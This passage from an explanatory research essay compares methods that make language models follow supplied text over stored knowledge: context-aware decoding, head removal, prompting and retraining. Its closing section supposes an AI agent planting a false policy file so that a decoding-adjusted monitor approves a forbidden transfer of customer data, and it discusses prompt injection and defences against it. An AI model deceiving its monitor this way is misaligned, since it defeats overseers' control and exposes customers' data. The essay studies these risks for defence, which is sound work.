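These results seem to conflict with the grading tests, in which GPT-5 and the larger Qwen-3 thinking model followed false keys far better than models that answered directly. Thinking also raised most scores on Inverse IFEval. On the older contest tasks, Jason Wei and colleagues found that adding reasoning steps to a worked example turned many U-shaped trends into steadily rising ones.

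A likely explanation is that reasoning helps when the model reasons about the standard and hurts when it has to solve a problem like one it has practised. A grader with an answer key only has to compare two short texts, and reasoning about the comparison keeps it focused on the key. A model with an altered puzzle has to solve it, and each step can lead it back towards the familiar solution. Jang and colleagues measured this drift by counting the paragraphs of reasoning that resembled the solution to the original problem more than the solution to the altered one. Accuracy held up until these made up about 40% of the paragraphs, then fell sharply. In attempts that ended in a wrong answer, their share grew as the reasoning went on.

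The explanation also fits GPT-4o's trouble with science answer keys, where reasoning led it to recall the true answer and grade by it instead of the key. When the instruction is something like avoiding commas, the reasoning is about something else, so the model can overlook it.

A direct test would give one overseer false answer keys and have it grade in two ways: solving each question before grading, or only comparing the candidate's answer with the key. If the explanation is right, the overseer should override the key more often when it solves the question first.

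### Giving the text more weight

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next word. An operator who can see those probabilities can change them before the model picks a word. *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) introduced context-aware decoding, which changes the probabilities to make a model rely more on a supplied text. The method runs the model twice, once with the text and once without it.

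Call the question x, the supplied text c and a possible next word y. The text makes y more or less likely by this factor:

p(y | c, x) ÷ p(y | x)

The method raises the factor to a power a, which the operator chooses, and multiplies it by the word's ordinary probability:

score(y) = p(y | c, x)^(1+a) ÷ p(y | x)^a

Dividing each score by the total turns the scores back into probabilities. Setting a to 0 leaves the model unchanged.

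Suppose the question is the capital of Australia, the supplied passage names Melbourne, and only two words are possible. With a = 1:

| | Canberra | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|
| Probability without the passage | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Probability with the passage | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Score | 0.70² ÷ 0.95 = 0.52 | 0.30² ÷ 0.05 = 1.80 |
| New probability | 22% | 78% |

The model originally favoured Canberra despite the passage, but with the method it favours Melbourne. Its stored knowledge gives odds of 19 to 1 for Canberra, and the passage divides those odds by about 8, leaving 2.3 to 1. The method divides them by about 8 again, leaving about 0.3 to 1. In general, the method counts stored knowledge once and the text 1 + a times.

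That only partly answers the argument that firmer beliefs produce more overrides. If a later model began with odds of 190 to 1 and the passage had the same effect, dividing by 8 twice would still leave odds of nearly 3 to 1 in favour of Canberra. The operator would have to increase *a* as models learned more.

Douglas, Draguns and Gavenčiak (2024), in *Mitigating the Influence of Distractor Tasks in LMs with Prior-Aware Decoding*, reach the same formula from a more hopeful assumption. They treat a model's output as a blend of two tendencies, one that does the intended task and one that continues a familiar pattern:

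p(model) ∝ p(task)^g × p(pattern)^(1−g)

Here g is the weight on the task, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Solving for the task gives:

p(task) ∝ p(model)^(1+a) ÷ p(pattern)^a, where a = (1 − g) ÷ g

If both tendencies have equal weight, setting a = 1 removes the familiar pattern completely, however strong it is. More knowledge would then do no harm as long as g stayed the same. But nobody knows g in advance, and if a is too high, it amplifies random errors in the model's probabilities.

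To estimate the pattern, the researchers give the model a weakened prompt without the task description. One full prompt tells the model to treat numbers as text and then asks for the first digit of "23+63". The weakened prompt contains only the question, which makes the model more likely to do the sum and answer 8 instead of 2. The formula extends the change from the weakened prompt to the full one further in the same direction. Across eleven models and four tasks, three of them from the inverse scaling contest, it improved 41 of 44 results, with a median gain of 40 percentage points.

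The results from Shi and colleagues are a rough check on whether the remedy works as well on larger models. The table shows how often, in percent, models gave the substituted answer when a name in the passage had been swapped.

| Family and sizes | Ordinary, smaller to larger | Context-aware, smaller to larger |
|---|---|---|
| OPT, 13 and 30 billion | 18.8 to 14.7 | 36.9 to 29.0 |
| GPT-Neo, 3 and 20 billion | 19.1 to 16.1 | 41.2 to 36.8 |
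| LLaMA, 13 and 30 billion | 11.7 to 9.6 | 36.7 to 37.7 |
| FLAN-T5, 3 and 11 billion | 71.4 to 73.0 | 73.3 to 77.1 |

The method probably removes only part of the stored knowledge. If it removed all of it, the corrected scores should not fall as models get larger, but they fell in OPT and GPT-Neo, though not in LLaMA and FLAN-T5. FLAN-T5, the only family here with instruction training, needed much less correction in the first place.

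Context-aware decoding also makes some correct answers wrong. Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, tested it on six instruction-trained models. Scores rose by 7.8 points on passages that contradicted a known fact but fell by 2.1 points on ordinary passages. One ordinary passage credited Rashida Jones as the character Zooey Rice. When asked who played Zooey, a model using this method answered "Zooey Rice". The method favours words that the passage makes much more likely, and Jones's name was already likely without the passage, so the passage raised its probability only a little.

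On those averages, the method helps more than it hurts only if more than about a fifth of the texts contradict the model. Few answer keys are that bad, and an operator whose key had 5% false entries would lose more than they gained. The figures come from question answering, so the threshold for grading could be different.

Lee, Park and Lim reduce the damage by handling the effects of the instruction and the passage separately. They compare the full prompt with one that tells the model to ignore the passage and one that contains an unrelated passage. Replacing the passage changed the model's word probabilities a median of 22 times as much as reversing the instruction did. But the instruction mattered mostly when the passage contradicted the model's memory, so they could amplify the instruction's effect without changing results on ordinary passages as much. Scores rose by 7.2 points on contradictory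 passages and 0.8 on ordinary ones. The method takes about three times as much computation, and the operator needs access to the model's probabilities.

### Heads that recall and heads that copy

Other researchers have intervened inside the model. Language models contain many attention heads, components that draw information from earlier words as the model writes the next one. In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) gave models the sentence "The capital of France is Rome" and asked for the capital. By switching off parts of the models, they traced the conflict between stored knowledge and the prompt to heads in the later layers. What they call memory heads retrieved "Paris" from stored knowledge, while context heads copied "Rome" from the prompt.

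Removing selected memory heads raised the share of answers that followed the prompt from 50.3% to 88.8%, on average over eight models. Removing context heads raised the share that followed the models' stored knowledge from 49.7% to 93.7%. The models kept their other weights, so the same knowledge could produce either behaviour.

However, the heads' roles are less distinct than those names suggest. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) identified the four heads in Google's Gemma 2B whose removal did most to make the model follow a single false sentence. When a whole paragraph supported the false answer, removing two of those four heads had the opposite effect. Removals also interfered with one another. In a test of restoring the model's stored answer, removing the best three heads raised that answer's probability from 0.03 to 0.24, but removing the best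 ten raised it only to 0.14.

A head can switch roles because it works on whatever the earlier layers pass to it. The researchers analysed a simplified model that had to learn both to recall facts and copy from its prompt. The same word in a question could call for either task, so training built both abilities into one head. That head copies if an earlier head supplies the information needed for copying, and otherwise recalls a fact.

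Their remedy is to run the model twice. The first run records the outputs of a few chosen heads, and the second adds scaled copies of those outputs, so each correction comes from an unmodified run. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on five tests of how well the model follows the prompt.

| Method | Gemma 2B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 45.0 | 34.9 | 43.4 |
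| Instruction in the prompt | 47.4 | 39.5 | 46.9 |
| Context-aware decoding | 51.1 | 41.4 | 51.2 |
| Removing heads | 60.0 | 51.9 | 55.6 |
| Running twice | 66.2 | 66.6 | 66.8 |

The instruction may have helped so little because none of these models had been trained to follow instructions. Running the model twice also restored stored answers that a false paragraph had almost completely suppressed. Because the method works in both directions, it comes close to making a model controllable.

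Interventions like these need access to the weights, which operators of commercial models don't have. They may also need adjusting for each use. *CUB* (2025), a comparison of such techniques, had to choose for each dataset how many heads to remove. An operator who changed from answer keys to content policies might have to choose again.

### Reminders and practice

Anyone can change a prompt, but general warnings have had modest effects. Strictly instructing the model to follow the passage, even when it contradicted the model's own knowledge, gained 3.4 points on one of Lee, Park and Lim's tests and 1.2 on another. *LLMInertia* probes the model for learned associations that the input might trigger, then adds specific reminders about them to the prompt. This raised accuracy by up to 35.68% on datasets designed to trigger such associations, but the probing takes extra work for each input.

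*Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) suggests another prompt, "Flag & Reason". It attributes models' errors in reasoning about imaginary worlds to a failure to suppress beliefs that contradict a premise, not to poor logic. The prompt is meant to make the model notice the contradiction before it reasons, as people do when they deliberately set a belief aside. This would suit an overseer that flags doubtful entries. The risk is that drawing attention to a belief strengthens it. In earlier tests, models that mentioned a conflict usually kept their stored answer.

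Operators can also rewrite the standard as code, which helped the larger Llama models with strange game rules. Xu and colleagues suggest that code makes a model treat rules as constraints to execute. Writing the standard as code might work for a word limit, but hardly for a harassment policy.

Retraining, unlike a reminder, gives a model practice at applying premises it would normally reject. *Conflict-Aware Fusion* (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion and 8 billion parameters on logic problems in which an essential rule was missing or the rules contradicted each other. An automatic checker decided the reward, so the models couldn't earn it by writing a persuasive argument. Both reached near-perfect scores on new problems from the same test, where GPT-4o resolved 56.0% of the contradictions. GPT-4o had no such practice, so the comparison shows how much practice can add but doesn't show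 that the small models reason better in general.

Earlier results, together with the experiments on attention heads, are good evidence that overriding is largely a habit. When Longpre and colleagues added altered passages to a model's training data, its reliance on memorised answers almost disappeared. Symbol tuning restored models' ability to follow flipped labels. But Goyal and colleagues found that ordinary training can bring the habit back when the supplied texts mostly agree with what the model already knows. Developers would therefore have to keep including training examples that contradict what the model knows.

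A judge could practise in the same way, using a true and a false answer key for each question and earning a reward only when both verdicts are right, as in Minder and colleagues' measure of pair accuracy. But the training might not carry over from short answers to long documents, and it could teach the judge to stop noticing errors that its operator would want to know about.

### Planted text

The main drawback of these remedies is that an overseer that relies more on the text it is given will also rely more on bad text. Lee, Park and Lim advise anyone whose system retrieves passages from outside sources to check those passages before using the method.

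Suppose a monitor gives odds of 50 to 1 that an agent's transfer of customer data breaks the rules. The agent has planted a false policy that permits the transfer, and reading it divides the monitor's odds by 10. The odds of a breach are still 5 to 1, so the monitor blocks the transfer. Context-aware decoding with a = 1 divides the odds by 10 a second time, to 0.5 to 1, and the monitor lets the transfer through.

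The operator could avoid this by removing only the genuine policy for the comparison run and leaving the agent's files in both runs. The formula would then count the genuine policy twice and the planted one once. Douglas and colleagues took this approach when they tested their method on prompt injection. They removed the original instruction and left the injected command in place, so the formula strengthened the instruction relative to the command.

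Retraining could teach the same distinction. Training would place the same false sentence in the operator's answer key in some examples and in a candidate's submission in others, and reward the model for following it only when it appears in the key. Both approaches require the operator to keep trusted and untrusted text apart. The operator can't do that when a monitor has to find the relevant policy among files that an agent can edit. In that case, a monitor that has learned the company's real rules may be safer if it somewhat resists following policy text that contradicts them.
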